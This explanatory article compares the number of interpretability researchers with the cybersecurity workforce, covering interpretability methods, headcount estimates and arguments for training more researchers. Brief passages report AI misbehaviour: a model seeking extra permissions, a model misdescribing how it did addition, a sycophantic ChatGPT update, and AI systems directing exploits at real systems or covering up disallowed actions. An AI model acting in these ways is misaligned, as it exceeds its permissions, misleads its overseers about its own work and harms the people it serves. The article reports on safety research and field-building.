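# Why interpretability research has far fewer trained people than cybersecurity, and what that means for training more

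## What interpretability researchers and cybersecurity workers do

Cybersecurity workers protect computers, networks and data from people who try to break into, damage or steal from them. Interpretability researchers study the internal workings of AI models to learn how they compute their outputs. In mechanistic interpretability, the best-known branch, researchers try to identify the internal parts and steps that produce a particular behaviour. Interpretability is part of technical AI safety, the research and engineering meant to keep AI systems from causing serious harm.

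Millions of people work in cybersecurity and, by counts from 2024 and 2025, at most a few hundred work in interpretability. The difference interests people who do field-building, the deliberate work of enlarging or improving a field through training, funding, jobs and institutions. Its implications for training depend partly on the two groups' daily work, which is rather different.

### Why reading the code is not enough

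An ordinary program follows instructions that a person wrote. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of a food delivery app that lets customers tip the driver. A programmer wrote the tipping feature, and another programmer can find the code for it. A language model, the kind of AI system that writes text, also has code, but that code mostly describes arithmetic. How the model answers a question depends on billions of numbers called parameters, which nobody chose individually. An automatic training process adjusted them repeatedly until the model predicted text well. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that developers need only design this process, and that in almost all cases they do not understand the mechanisms it produces.

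Researchers also cannot rely on a model's own account of how it reached an answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how a model added 36 and 59. One path of computation estimated the total while another worked out the last digit exactly, and the two combined to give 95. When researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the school method of carrying the one. Anthropic guesses that the model learned to explain addition from explanations people had written, but learned to add in some other way.

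So the researcher looks inside the model. Anyone with access to the computer it runs on can record every number in it, but finding out what the numbers mean is hard. A model consists largely of simple units called neurons, each of which puts out a number, its activation, as the model processes text. Early researchers hoped to find one neuron for each concept. They found some, but most neurons respond to several unrelated things. This happens because a network can represent more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them, which researchers call superposition.

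### Probes, sparse autoencoders and interventions

A probe tests for a concept that the researcher has picked in advance. In the simplest version, the researcher runs the model on many texts about a concept such as cats and averages the activations. The average defines a direction in the space of possible activations, and when later activity points close to that direction, the model is probably processing something about cats. The blog Astral Codex Ten calls this "the dumbest possible technique" and a workhorse of the field. A probe's quality depends on the texts used to build it, and it detects only a correlation, so the concept may be present without affecting the model's answer.

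Researchers can use a sparse autoencoder to find concepts in a model without listing them in advance. It is a second network, trained to rewrite the model's activations as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all zero, from which it can rebuild the original activations. Because so few entries in the list can be non-zero at once, each one tends to correspond to one recognisable thing. Researchers call the entries features. One that Amodei mentions responded to genres of music that express discontent. Anthropic found more than 30 million features in one mid-sized model, Claude 3 Sonnet, and Amodei thinks that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more. A person or another AI system then has to read the texts that activate a feature and label it, and the label can be wrong. Astral Codex Ten describes a feature that researchers took to mean "God" but that might respond to any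 vaguely awe-inspiring passage, or to text with no visible connection to religion.

Researchers test whether a model uses a feature by turning the feature up or down while the model runs and comparing the outputs. When Anthropic turned up a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model mentioned the bridge in unrelated conversations. The results can also be unexpected. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the test report published with the model, covers cases in which the model tried to gain extra permissions on the computer it was running on. According to Astral Codex Ten, when researchers suppressed the features for security risks and unsafe code, the model became more aggressive. Those features had been part of the computation that restrained it.

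### An alert and an answer

Suppose a company's security analyst sees an alert that someone's mailbox has a new rule forwarding mail to an outside address. Attackers who have broken into an account often create such rules, for instance to send themselves a copy of every message containing the word "invoice". Employees also create them for good reasons, so the analyst has to work out whether an attacker created this one.

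Microsoft's *Alert classification for suspicious inbox forwarding rules* sets out how an analyst investigates such an alert. The analyst first checks that the destination is not another of the user's mailboxes or an address inside the company, then examines the rule's filters. Keywords related to finance or passwords are suspicious, and so is a rule with no filter that forwards everything. Next, the analyst looks at the internet address from which the rule was created, the user's earlier sign-ins and any other alerts on the account. Most of the searching is done with five ready-made database queries, which need only a name, a date or an address filled in. One compares the user's internet provider with the past 30 days, and another finds colleagues whose mail goes to the same destination. Finally, the analyst grades the alert as a true or false positive. If it is a true positive, the set procedure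 is to disable the rule, reset the account's credentials and search for whatever else the intruder did.

Some security work requires more judgement than this. *Cybersecurity Incident & Vulnerability Response Playbooks* (2021), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), covers major break-ins at federal civilian agencies, and some of its numbered steps are open-ended. At step 4b, responders form a hypothesis about what the intruder was trying to reach. At step 4g, they look for hostile behaviour that may well resemble normal use. But step 4d gives that judgement some structure by listing what the team must have before its technical analysis counts as complete, including a verified incident, a known scope, and the method by which the intruder kept access.

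Interpretability researchers study how a model reaches its answers. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave the model Claude 3.5 Haiku an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the model supplied "Austin". They couldn't tell from the correct answer alone how the model had reached it. The model may have worked out "Texas" first, or it may have simply absorbed the pairing of Dallas and Austin from its training text.

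Most neurons mix several meanings, so the researchers built a substitute for part of the model, a network with 30 million features trained to reproduce the activity of the model's neurons in a more readable form. They used it to compute a graph showing which features influenced which others in producing the answer "Austin", then removed the weak links. Working by hand, they read samples of the text that activated each feature, labelled the features, and put related ones into groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". The simplified graph pointed to both explanations, with a chain from Dallas to Texas to Austin and a shortcut alongside it.

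That graph described the stand-in, so it was only a hypothesis about the model itself. To test it, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed one group of features at a time in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they suppressed the Dallas group, activity in the Texas group fell, the "say a capital" group hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. They then ran the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas to find the features for California. When they ran the original sentence with the California features turned up and the Texas features turned down, the model answered "Sacramento".

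Some of this work is becoming routine. Anthropic (2025) released software for drawing such graphs in May 2025, and anyone can now use it on models whose parameters are public. The order of work is also fairly settled. Sharkey and colleagues describe three steps for studying an engine, a piece of software or a neural network, which are to take it apart, propose what each part does, and test the proposal. They list open problems under each step, beginning with what to count as a part. Security analysts, by contrast, don't have to question whether an internet address is the right unit of analysis. The question was still open in interpretability in November 2026, when Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, went back to single neurons and argued that they are easier to interpret than earlier researchers assumed. Neurons picked by their method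 generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search did, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

The researcher has to work out most of the rest: which question to ask, how to group the features, what comparison would expose a mistake, and when the evidence is good enough to stop. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they needed a few hours to understand one graph, even for a prompt of a few dozen words. Sometimes the starting hypothesis is wrong. The same team set out to show that the model writes rhyming verse without planning ahead, and found that it often activated candidate rhyme words before beginning a line. They call their field "pre-paradigmatic", meaning that researchers have not yet agreed on the right concepts to work with.

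### Kinds of work

Cybersecurity jobs fall into five broad kinds. Operations staff, like the analyst above, watch systems, handle alerts and respond to break-ins. Engineers design and build secure software and networks. Compliance staff write policies and check that the organisation meets its legal and contractual duties. Testers attack their employer's or client's systems, with permission, to find weak points before someone else does. Researchers look for new kinds of vulnerability and new defences.

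The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) keeps a more formal list, the NICE Framework, which employers and colleges use to describe jobs and courses. NIST's *Getting Started with the NICE Framework* divided the work into 41 roles as of July 2025:

| Category | Work | Roles |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight and governance | Leadership, policy, management of risk | 16 |
| Design and development | Research, design, building and testing of secure systems | 9 |
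| Implementation and operation | Running and maintaining systems | 7 |
| Protection and defence | Finding and analysing threats, investigating incidents | 7 |
| Investigation | Cybercrime cases and digital evidence | 2 |

The role that NIST added in April 2026 covers risks in the supply chains of technology products and belongs to the oversight category, which was already the largest (NIST, *NICE Framework Components v2.2.0*, 2026). Only one of the 41 roles has "research" in its name. Its tasks include designing new security tools, but also identifying procurement requirements and correlating incident data (CISA, *Technology Research and Development*). Because NIST counts roles rather than people, these figures don't show what share of workers do research, and some research is done under other titles. Still, the great majority of the roles are for people who apply, run, check or manage existing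 methods.

Interpretability has almost no equivalents of those other roles. Its engineers build tools for experiments, and its testers test hypotheses about models. Almost everyone in the field does research or directly supports it, so newcomers have to learn to do research. A beginner in security can instead start by following a procedure to work through a queue of alerts.

The mix of jobs also makes it hard to count workers. As NIST (2025) notes, legal advisers, project managers and database administrators can all have security responsibilities, and many of them work on security only part of the time. A common solution is to count full-time equivalents (FTE), where one FTE is the work of one full-time employee. Two academics who each spend half their time on interpretability would count as one FTE, rather than as two people.

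### Two short histories

Cybersecurity as an organised service dates from November 1988. On 2 November Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program that copied itself across the early internet and made thousands of computers unusably slow. That month DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, set up the first computer emergency response team, at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, to take reports of attacks and coordinate the people dealing with them. Other response teams followed, and in 1990 a group of them founded an international forum. As commerce moved online, companies hired their own security staff, and laws and professional certificates for the work followed. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the NICE workforce framework in 2017, and Congress created the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security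 Agency (CISA) in 2018. In May 2021 the president ordered standard response procedures for the civilian government, and CISA published them as playbooks that November.

Mechanistic interpretability is much younger than cybersecurity. According to Amodei, researchers in its first era, from 2014 to 2020, studied image models and found neurons that responded to wheels or cars. In 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues at OpenAI published work on "circuits", the connections through which such neurons build on each other. A car detector, for example, takes input from wheel detectors that are active below it in the picture. Olah and Amodei then left to found Anthropic with others, turned to language models in 2021, and encountered the problem of superposition. Sparse autoencoders offered a way around it in 2023, and the field received tens of millions of dollars. According to Astral Codex Ten, researchers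 had grown discouraged by 2024 and 2025. Different teams found different features when they mapped the same model, and the maps generally did no better than simpler methods at practical tasks such as lie detection.

The tracing work on Dallas and Austin appeared in March 2025. In December 2025, Smith and seven co-authors announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind had moved away from ambitious reverse engineering and towards problems it could solve directly. By April 2026, Anthropic was regularly using interpretability in its tests of new models. It used a probe to estimate how often Claude Mythos Preview registered that it was in a test, and got figures between 8 and 17 percent. In its later assessment of Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reported signs inside the model that it represented some of its reckless actions as transgressive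 while carrying them out.

Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update*, dated 3 December, that Anthropic's team used to aim for a full understanding of a model's mechanisms but now favours work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The change is partly because newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only the text may miss more. Much of the team's recent effort has gone into investigating incidents, including cases in which AI systems directed cyber exploits at real people and systems or tried to cover up disallowed actions. The investigators want to know what was happening inside the model when it acted and what in the situation drove its decision.

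## How many people work in each field

### ISC2's 5.5 million

The usual figure for the cybersecurity workforce comes from ISC2, which certifies security professionals and surveys them every year. Its *Global Cybersecurity Workforce Prepares for an AI-Driven World* (2024) put the figure at 5,468,173 people. ISC2 calls this the active workforce. It excludes the workforce gap, which is ISC2's estimate of how many more workers organisations say they need.

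No register of the world's security workers exists, so ISC2 starts with the United States, where the statistics are good, and estimates the American workforce in three ways. First, it surveys how many security professionals organisations of each size employ and multiplies the averages by official counts of American businesses in each size band. In a hypothetical example, if firms with 100 to 249 employees averaged two security workers each and the country had 100,000 such firms, that band would contribute 200,000 people. Second, ISC2 takes related figures from other bodies, such as the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' estimate of the number of cybersecurity analysts, and adjusts them to its own criteria. Third, it projects earlier years' totals forward. It combines the three methods to keep any single number from dominating the result.

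For most other countries ISC2 has no reliable equivalent of the Bureau's figure, so it substitutes one derived from the American result. Any error in the American estimate therefore carries over into those countries' estimates. ISC2 takes the business statistics mainly from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The total leaves out China and India because ISC2 lacked reliable data for them. Both surely employ many security workers, and to that extent 5.5 million is too low.

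Other features of the method could push the total up. ISC2 surveys people who are responsible for security at their workplaces, so it misses small firms where nobody has that responsibility. In describing its method, ISC2 doesn't explain how it allows for such firms. There are so many small firms that even a slight error in their average would change the total a good deal. ISC2 also gives no margin of error, and the 0.1 percent rise in its total from 2023 to 2024 could easily be noise. Growth in Asia-Pacific, the Middle East and Africa offset losses in Europe and the Americas that year.

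A bigger uncertainty is who counts as a security worker. In 2020 ISC2 surveyed only people who spent at least a quarter of their working time on security, but that limit no longer applies to the survey. Of the 15,852 people who took part in April and May 2024, 13 percent spent less than a quarter of a typical week on security, another 1 percent spent no time on it, and only 19 percent spent the whole week on it. About one in nine was an IT manager or IT director, jobs in which security is often one duty among several. ISC2 doesn't mention a minimum share of time for including someone in its workforce total.

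The 5.5 million people in cybersecurity amount to roughly 3.4 million full-time equivalents (FTEs), based on survey answers about how much of the week respondents spend on security. ISC2 reports these answers in bands, and this estimate uses the middle of each one, so a person in the 50 to 74 percent band counts as 0.62 of a worker. By this measure, the average respondent spends about 63 percent of the week on security. Using the bottom of every band gives 2.9 million FTEs, and using the top gives 4.0 million. These estimates assume that the respondents resemble the whole workforce, which is doubtful because half were managers or executives and only 3 percent held entry-level or junior posts.

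The 2024 total is also ageing. ISC2's *Cybersecurity Professionals Navigate Evolving Workplaces While Seizing New Opportunities* (2025) draws on 16,029 survey responses but gives no new workforce total. ISC2 also dropped its estimate of the gap, explaining that respondents now cared more about missing skills than about missing people. No 2026 edition seems to have appeared by early December 2026. *Cybersecurity Jobs Report, 2026 through September* (2026), from the recruitment firm CyberSN, counted 235,786 American security job postings in the first nine months of the year, 26.4 percent fewer than in the same months of 2025. Postings can fall while employment holds steady, so this doesn't show that the workforce has shrunk, but it does make rapid growth since 2024 less likely, at least in the United States.

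### Counts of interpretability researchers

Nobody runs an annual survey of interpretability researchers. The published numbers come from people in or near the field who either made a list of researchers or guessed.

In April 2024, Chris Olah and four colleagues estimated in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* that there were perhaps 50 full-time positions in mechanistic interpretability. Their own team had 17 people, about a third of that total. It had hired ten people during 2023 and expected to keep growing. The estimate appeared in a notice about job openings, with no explanation of the method. It excludes part-time positions and other branches of interpretability.

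In the 2025 essay *On Optimism for Interpretability*, Eric Ho of Goodfire, an interpretability research company, gave a broader estimate. Ho's "best guess" was that the world had fewer than 150 full-time interpretability researchers, most of them at a handful of companies and academic laboratories. Ho gave no method either, and used the number to argue that the field had hardly been explored and deserved far more investment and talent, so a low figure suited the argument. But several people who know the field well, including Olah and Lee Sharkey, commented on drafts of the essay. The two guesses cover different groups of people, so the difference between 50 and 150 doesn't measure growth.

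Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (September 2025) is the only count built up from a list of organisations. It lists 70 organisations that had worked on technical AI safety and estimates the number of full-time equivalents (FTEs) at each. McAleese checked each organisation's staff page, LinkedIn and publications, then made what the post calls an intuitive guess. The 67 organisations still active had an estimated 604 FTEs between them. (The table's printed total is 645, but its rows add up to 629, including 25 FTEs at three organisations that had closed.) A separate table covers about 500 more people in AI policy, governance and advocacy.

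McAleese gave each organisation one category. Ten of them have the label "interpretability", and together they had 122 FTEs, a fifth of the active total:

| Organisation | FTEs |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 40 |
| Goodfire | 29 |
| Transluce | 15 |
| David Bau's research group | 12 |
| Timaeus | 8 |
| Tegmark's research group | 5 |
| Tilde | 5 |
| Guide Labs | 4 |
| Simplex | 2 |
| Decode Research | 2 |
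| **Total** | **122** |

Assigning each organisation one category works well for a small group with a single subject but badly for a large company. McAleese's figure of 40 for Anthropic covers all the company's technical safety staff, some of whom work outside its assigned category. McAleese lists Google DeepMind's 30 FTEs under "miscellaneous", although they include the mechanistic interpretability team that changed direction in 2025.

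Under extreme assumptions, these two choices could each change the total of 122 by roughly 20 to 30 people. The total would fall to 99 if Anthropic's interpretability team had stayed at 17 people, its size in April 2024. It would rise to 152, close to Ho's 150, if all of Google DeepMind's 30 worked on interpretability and Anthropic's 40 stayed in the count.

The estimates for individual organisations may also be too low. One reader of the post thought that Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, and another was surprised at how few researchers the table gave the two big companies. McAleese agreed that both figures might be too low, because the companies had been growing quickly and some of their staff worked on safety only part of the time. A third reader noticed that the post's estimates for past years were all higher than those in McAleese's 2022 count. The estimate of technical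 researchers in 2016, for example, had risen from fewer than 50 to more than 100. The reader argued that if McAleese keeps discovering people who had been in the field for years, the current total is probably also 50 to 100 percent too low.

Part of that rise comes from how researchers were counted. The new count assumes that each organisation has always had its present staff, so it lists 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010. It also includes more organisations than the old count, though it still missed some. When a reader listed further organisations on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the analysis, McAleese replied that none had come up in the original search. Applying the reader's correction to interpretability alone would raise the count from 122 FTEs to between 183 and 244.

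Most of the missing people are probably at universities. Only two of the ten organisations in the table are academic groups, though academics publish a great deal on AI safety. Two of the largest machine-learning conferences, ICLR and ICML, accepted 999 papers on AI safety in 2026. A search of the 954 available texts found a confirmed link to a known safety organisation, training programme or funder in only 150. The search covered only the opening page and the acknowledgements, so it will have missed some links, and the papers cover all of AI safety. Still, most of their authors evidently work outside the organisations that a list like McAleese's starts from. Many will be students or professors with other interests, who would add less to a count of FTEs than to a count of people.

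More recent headcounts are hard to find. In spring 2026, MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with research mentors, paid a contractor to map every AI safety organisation, including its staff and spending, and planned to publish the results later that year. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* (2026), the contractor's own account, describes some of the difficulties. Several funders held senior or advisory roles at organisations they had funded, and one was listed at four, so adding up staff pages would count that person four times. Staff pages also tend to omit contractors, including the one doing this count. Some organisations spend only part of their money on AI. One incubator for young researchers also covers biosecurity, climate and global health, and puts perhaps 10 to 25 percent of its effort into AI risk.

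Two databases may eventually improve this count. Trace, built by the funding platform Manifund, tracks grants in AI safety, but according to *Announcing Trace*, information about each organisation's team is only planned. A grant proposal on Manifund describes ATLAS, a directory that lists 754 people and 183 organisations across AI safety. The people listed don't necessarily hold full-time posts, and the proposal gives no separate number for interpretability. The 2025 figures are therefore the best available, but they are probably too low by now because a good deal of new money reached AI safety in 2026, after the MATS survey ended.

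### How the ratio depends on the definition

Dividing 5.5 million security workers by Ho's 150 interpretability researchers gives a ratio of about 37,000 to 1. The ratio is about 45,000 to 1 with the 122 FTEs from McAleese's table, and 110,000 to 1 with Olah's 50 positions. These ratios overstate the gap because the security figure includes people who spend an afternoon a week on the work, while the interpretability figures include only full-time researchers or their equivalent.

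The lower rows of the table below match the two sides more closely.

| Cybersecurity | Interpretability or AI safety | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 million people | 50 full-time mechanistic posts (Anthropic, 2024) | 110,000 to 1 |
| 5.5 million people | 122 FTEs (McAleese, 2025) | 45,000 to 1 |
| 5.5 million people | 150 full-time researchers (Goodfire, 2025) | 37,000 to 1 |
| 3.4 million FTEs | 122 FTEs | 28,000 to 1 |
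| 1 million people who do nothing else | 150 full-time researchers | 7,000 to 1 |
| 3.4 million FTEs | 604 FTEs in all technical AI safety | 5,600 to 1 |
| 55,000 people in digital forensics | 150 full-time researchers | 370 to 1 |

The figure of 1 million is based on the 19 percent of ISC2's respondents who spend their whole work week on security. It is the natural figure to compare with Ho's estimate, which also excludes people who divide their time. Using it reduces the ratio to a fifth of what it was.

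The last two rows address a different mismatch: cybersecurity is a whole profession, while interpretability is only a branch of a field. It makes more sense to compare two whole fields or two branches. Digital forensics is a reasonable choice of branch, since its practitioners examine a machine for evidence of what happened on it. One percent of ISC2's respondents gave it as the focus of their role, which would be about 55,000 people worldwide. ISC2 rounds to whole percentages, so the true number could be up to 50% higher or lower. Even so, the ratio of people in digital forensics to people in interpretability is in the hundreds.

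Correcting the interpretability side makes less difference. If McAleese's table missed half the people in the field, every ratio based on it would halve, so 28,000 to 1 would become 14,000 to 1. For that ratio to fall to 100 to 1, the field would have to contain 34,000 FTEs, and nobody suggests it is that large.

### Researchers compared with researchers

All these comparisons are between interpretability researchers and security workers who are mostly practitioners, even in forensics. A fairer comparison would count only security researchers, but ISC2's survey doesn't give that number because its published results don't list research as a specialism. Security researchers must have chosen another specialism, such as cryptography, or been among the 3 percent who chose "other". Published papers are a better guide to how many there are.

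*Key trends in global cybersecurity research*, from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory, counted about 210,000 cybersecurity articles from 2017 to 2022, an average of 35,000 a year. The Chinese Academy of Sciences alone published 2,257 of them.

The most systematic figures on interpretability come from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three leading machine-learning conferences, which together accepted 55,794 papers between 2019 and the summer of 2026. A language model sorted all of them by title and abstract and placed 2,328 under AI safety, of which 657 were mainly about interpretability. That is less than a third of the number of security papers one Chinese institution published in six years.

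The yearly numbers are closer, because most of the interpretability papers are recent. In 2025 the conferences accepted 744 safety papers. If interpretability's share was 28 percent, as it was over the whole period, about 210 of those were interpretability papers. ETO's yearly average for security is 170 times as large. Security publishing also grew by 57 percent between 2017 and 2022, and if that pace continued, the ratio for 2025 would be about 270 to 1. An estimate of around 200 to 1 seems reasonable.

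It is almost certainly too high, though, because the two counts differ in scope. ETO includes articles from every sort of journal and conference, provided they have an English title or abstract, while the interpretability count includes only papers accepted by one of three conferences that reject at least 70 percent of submissions. That leaves out workshop papers and anything that researchers published only on their own websites, as Anthropic did with its study of the Dallas and Austin prompt. ETO also defines security broadly, and most of its ten most-cited security articles concern machine learning or blockchains. The interpretability count uses a narrow definition, because the language model had a separate category for research on reliable and explainable AI, some of which other people would call interpretability.

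ETO's security count also omits articles published only in Chinese, and ETO suggests that companies such as Google and Microsoft may keep much of their security research private. Including this work would raise the ratio, but probably by less than the difference in scope lowers it.

One way to allow for the selectiveness of the three conferences is to count only the most-cited tenth of each year's security articles, which ETO treats as a separate group of about 3,500 a year. The ratio to the 210 interpretability papers is then 17 to 1, or 27 to 1 if security publishing continued to grow as before. Conference reviewers select papers before publication, while citations accumulate afterward, so the two filters don't select the same kind of paper. The ratio among the more prominent research in each field is therefore only a rough estimate, at around 20 to 1.

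Security research is perhaps 20 times as large as interpretability research when counting prominent papers, and up to about 200 times as large when counting every security article. Both ratios are far smaller than the headcount ratio of 37,000 to 1. Most of the headcount gap comes from practitioner jobs, which interpretability lacks. The research gap has been closing quickly. In 2022 the three conferences accepted 48 papers on AI safety of any kind, and in 2026 two of them had accepted 999 before the third took place.

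## The case for training many more interpretability researchers

Some leaders in interpretability think the field's small size is itself a reason to expand it. Eric Ho, who heads the interpretability company Goodfire, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have both argued this at length. Ho mainly argues that much remains to be discovered, and Amodei that there may be little time left to do it.

### Ho: most of the discoveries are still ahead

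Ho thinks the problem is more tractable than it looks. Biologists have made great progress even though they have to infer what a cell is doing from indirect, imperfect measurements. Interpretability researchers can read every number in a model and repeat an experiment as often as their computing budget allows. Early results also suggest that models have internal structure people can recognise. For example, Goodfire could recover a species' place on the tree of life from the activations of Evo 2, a model trained on genetic sequences.

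If the problem is tractable and fewer than 150 people have worked on it full-time, for only a few years, most of the good ideas are probably still untried. Ho compares interpretability with computer vision and language processing, which went from academic curiosities to world-changing technologies within a few years, and asks for "radically more investment, energy, and talent". Ho concedes that success isn't guaranteed and that nobody knows how much of a model's behaviour researchers will be able to explain.

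One of Ho's examples is an OpenAI update to ChatGPT in April 2025 that made it flatter users and urge them into impulsive actions. OpenAI's expert testers had noticed before the release that the model felt "off", but they had only that impression to go on. Ho thinks that with better interpretability tools, they might have traced the problem to its cause and fixed the model before releasing it.

The comparison with computer vision is weaker than it seems. That field grew through more data and computing power as well as more people, and its researchers had agreed on tests, such as sets of labelled photographs, that showed which methods worked best. Interpretability researchers still disagree about what to measure. Ho also places much hope in methods that improve with computing power and in AI agents that carry out the research. To the extent that those succeed, the field needs money more than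 people.

### Amodei: a race with model capability

In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, published in April 2025, Amodei describes "a race between interpretability and model intelligence". He wants researchers to be able to give a model something like a brain scan that would reveal many faults, including tendencies to lie or seek power. Developers would then correct the model and scan it again. He would bet strongly on this working within 5 to 10 years, which means between 2030 and 2035. But he thinks AI systems equal to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027.

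Amodei doesn't think the race is all or nothing, because each advance lets researchers diagnose more problems. He describes an exercise in which one team at Anthropic deliberately gave a model a fault and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, some using interpretability tools. This shows that the tools can be useful, but not that the teams needed them.

Amodei asks AI researchers in companies, universities and nonprofits to take up interpretability directly. He thinks it suits academics and independent researchers because much of it needs little computing power. He appeals especially to neuroscientists, who could collect data much more easily from artificial networks than from brains. Nearly all of these people are already scientists or engineers, so he is mostly asking trained people to change subject, which should take much less time than training beginners.

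He asks Google DeepMind and OpenAI to put more resources into interpretability. He adds that Anthropic will try to gain a commercial advantage from it, so competitors who dislike that prospect should invest too. In 2025 he made modest requests of governments. He wanted them to make companies disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability, but not yet to require interpretability "brain scans" of models, because nobody could say what such a law should demand. He also wanted controls on chip exports to China. If these gave democracies a lead of a year or two, they could use part of it to get interpretability working.

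Amodei has since asked for more. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he wrote that disclosure was no longer enough and that outside bodies should have to test the most powerful models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he called on companies to slow the growth of capabilities. He thought even an extra year or two, if researchers used it well, could greatly reduce the risk. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) added that whether people lose control of a model depends partly on how well they can look inside it.

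Both Ho and Amodei lead companies that would gain if more people and money entered the field. Goodfire markets itself as an interpretability company, and Amodei's 2025 essay advertises jobs on Anthropic's interpretability team. Export controls would also hold back some of Anthropic's competitors. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) makes a similar point about the proposal to slow down. He agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic is currently winning and questions whether the industry should police itself. These interests don't make the arguments wrong, but they are a reason to look for support from people with less to gain.

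### How long growth would take

McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* fitted a curve to the number of FTEs in technical AI safety since 2010 and found growth of 21 percent a year. If interpretability grew at that rate from its 122 FTEs in 2025, it would double about every 3.6 years and reach 1,000 FTEs in about 11 years, in 2036.

The true growth rate is probably higher. McAleese assumed that organisations never change size, which overstates the field's early size and so understates its growth. One reader guessed that at most 30 people worked in the field in 2015, and McAleese agreed that the estimate of about 50 was too high. Growth from 30 people to 604 FTEs in ten years is about 35 percent a year.

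Interpretability seems to have grown at a similar pace. By McAleese's method, the number of FTEs at its organisations rose from 40 in 2021 to 122 in 2025, or 32 percent a year. But 57 of the 122 work at six organisations founded in 2024, and a burst like that may not happen again. At 32 percent a year, the field would reach 1,000 FTEs in seven and a half years. If it had 244 FTEs in 2025, the most generous correction to McAleese's count, it would take about five years.

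The figure of 1,000 is arbitrary. A commenter on McAleese's post, using figures from ChatGPT with web search, points out that the Human Genome Project and CERN each had about 3,000 researchers, and suggests that a few thousand focused people can make progress on a major technical problem. The same commenter also mentions the Apollo programme, with about 400,000 workers, and Newton's law of gravitation, with one. Examples that vary this much can support almost any target. Another commenter replied that having too few people would be much worse than having too many.

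Whatever the target, models are changing faster than the field is growing. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models, measures the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. That length has doubled roughly every seven months for six years, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese account of a Business Insider report. At that pace, task length would double six times while interpretability, growing at 21 percent a year, doubled once. More recent evidence doesn't suggest a slowdown. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

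Nobody knows how many more researchers a doubling in AI capability calls for, so comparing growth in task length with growth in headcount is more useful for judging how long training can take. A doctorate usually takes four to six years, or seven to ten doublings at METR's pace. A fellowship, a funded placement in which a newcomer does research under a mentor, lasts some months, so the models are still fairly similar when it ends.

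Research priorities change quickly too. The change of direction that Smith and co-authors describe took Google DeepMind's interpretability team only about a year. Anthropic's team now plans 18 months ahead, and a student who starts a doctorate today will finish long after that. Some of what the student learns, such as how to design an experiment that could expose a mistake, will still be useful.

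If Amodei's dates are right, training can add only a limited number of people before powerful AI arrives. The field would have about 180 FTEs in 2027 if it grows 21 percent a year, and about 220 if it grows 35 percent. Delaying powerful AI by two years would let the field grow another 46 percent at the lower rate. Building a field of thousands before the most powerful systems arrive would therefore require a much longer delay, or many experienced scientists switching to interpretability.

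### Employers who cannot find people

Beth Barnes, who founded METR, has less to gain from a boom in interpretability than Ho or Amodei does, and she also thinks there are too few people. METR had 35 staff in August 2026. Barnes told Business Insider, according to 金融界, that she would like it to be many times larger and could raise the money, but that there weren't enough suitable people. The pay is high, with *Member of Technical Staff* (2026), a METR research post advertised in March, offering between $285,548 and $503,116 a year.

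Most of METR's work isn't interpretability, however. METR's *Careers* describes measuring what AI systems can do on their own, studying whether they can evade monitoring, and publishing risk assessments. Its advertisement *Member of Technical Staff, Research* has a similar focus on autonomy, the automation of AI research, and alignment (whether a system's aims match what people intended). Researchers can do much of this work by giving a model tasks and studying what it does.

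The remark closest to interpretability comes from Neev Parikh, a METR researcher, who said the shortage limited how many questions the team could study, especially about models' internal reasoning. Parikh would be very happy to see the field grow tenfold, which would take 12 years at 21 percent a year. But Parikh seems to have meant AI safety research in general, and "internal reasoning" could include reasoning that models write out as text, which people can study without looking at activations.

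METR's problem may not be a lack of training either. Its president, Chris Painter, said that METR pays about as much as the AI companies but offers no shares. Painter thought that more of those companies' employees might join if there were a clear regulatory system, and that the field could then grow very quickly. If that's right, many of the people METR needs already have the skills but work elsewhere, and better regulation or a different pay package might do more for METR than another training course.

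Independent auditors, which check AI companies' models or safety practices, face a similar shortage. In *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*, Irwin (2026) reports that there aren't enough skilled people for the strictest regime under discussion, a Massachusetts bill that would require an independent risk evaluation of models roughly every four months. She adds that training them may take longer than many realise, though she doesn't say how long.

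The auditing shortage is also broader than interpretability. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas who teaches some of the relevant skills, told Irwin that very few people can answer either the technical questions or the questions about a company's governance. The governance questions require knowledge of law and organisations. Nat Purser, of a nonprofit that designs standards for AI audits, thought the work would be very demanding but not impossible to staff.

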